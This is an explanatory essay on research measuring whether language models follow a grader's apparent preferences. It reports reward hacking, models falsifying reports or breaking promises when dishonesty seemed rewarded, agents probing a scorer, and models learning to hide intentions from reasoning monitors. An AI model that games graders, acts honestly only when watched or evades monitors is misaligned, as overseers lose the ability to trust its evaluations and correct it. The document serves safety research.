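Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed much less. If the later versions had only become better at absorbing documents, that gap should have grown too. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

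Coding style matters little, and a helpful model might reasonably be indifferent to it. The results on honesty are more worrying. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The documents taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. This made little difference to the early version of o3 but a large difference to the late one, whose honesty therefore depended partly on whether it believed honesty was being rewarded.

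Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already partly knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. Its grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a second model that Redwood had trained this way, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned little. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly showed which authority each model favored.

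These checks make it a fairly convincing measure of whose preferences a model follows. The original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points, so a model can have a considerable gap without any special training in reward hacking. But all the results come from models that have just read many documents about graders, which may make graders more prominent than in ordinary use. The main results also come from one training run of one model.

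Evidence from outside such experiments points in a similar direction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

### Approval as an end or as a means

A model may follow the grader because it values approval in itself, which is called terminal reward-seeking. In instrumental reward-seeking, it seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance because it expects a low score to lead to retraining that would change its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Their measure does not separate the two, since in either case the model would do what it believed the grader rewarded.

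Turner's objection, that training on reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward, mainly concerns terminal reward-seekers, which pursue reward for its own sake. A large grader gap is some evidence against a broad version of his view, but an instrumental reward-seeker, which pursues reward as a means to another goal, could produce the same gap. The gap also shows only that a model does what it thinks the grader likes, not that it would seize control of the reward if it could.

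Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers should behave differently once approval has no further effects. Suppose a model believed that a grader would score its work but that the developers would delete the score without using it. A terminal reward-seeker would still try to score well, while an instrumental one would have no reason to. An experiment could teach models this belief with the same kind of documents, but convincing them that the score had no consequences may be difficult if they are suspicious of tests.

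Either kind makes good results less informative to an evaluator. A model that behaves honestly because it thinks honesty earns a high score will do well on a test of honesty, but may behave differently when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues report related findings from two of Anthropic's system cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. The card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly keeps track of whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and that this can affect what it does. A model needs some awareness of a grader before it can adapt to it, but it can have that awareness without seeking the grader's approval.

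Penalising a model for visible signs of cheating could make the signs disappear without removing the cause. Rogero describes research in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and developers used the monitor's output as part of the training signal. The model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. METR is somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, partly because OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR argues that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.
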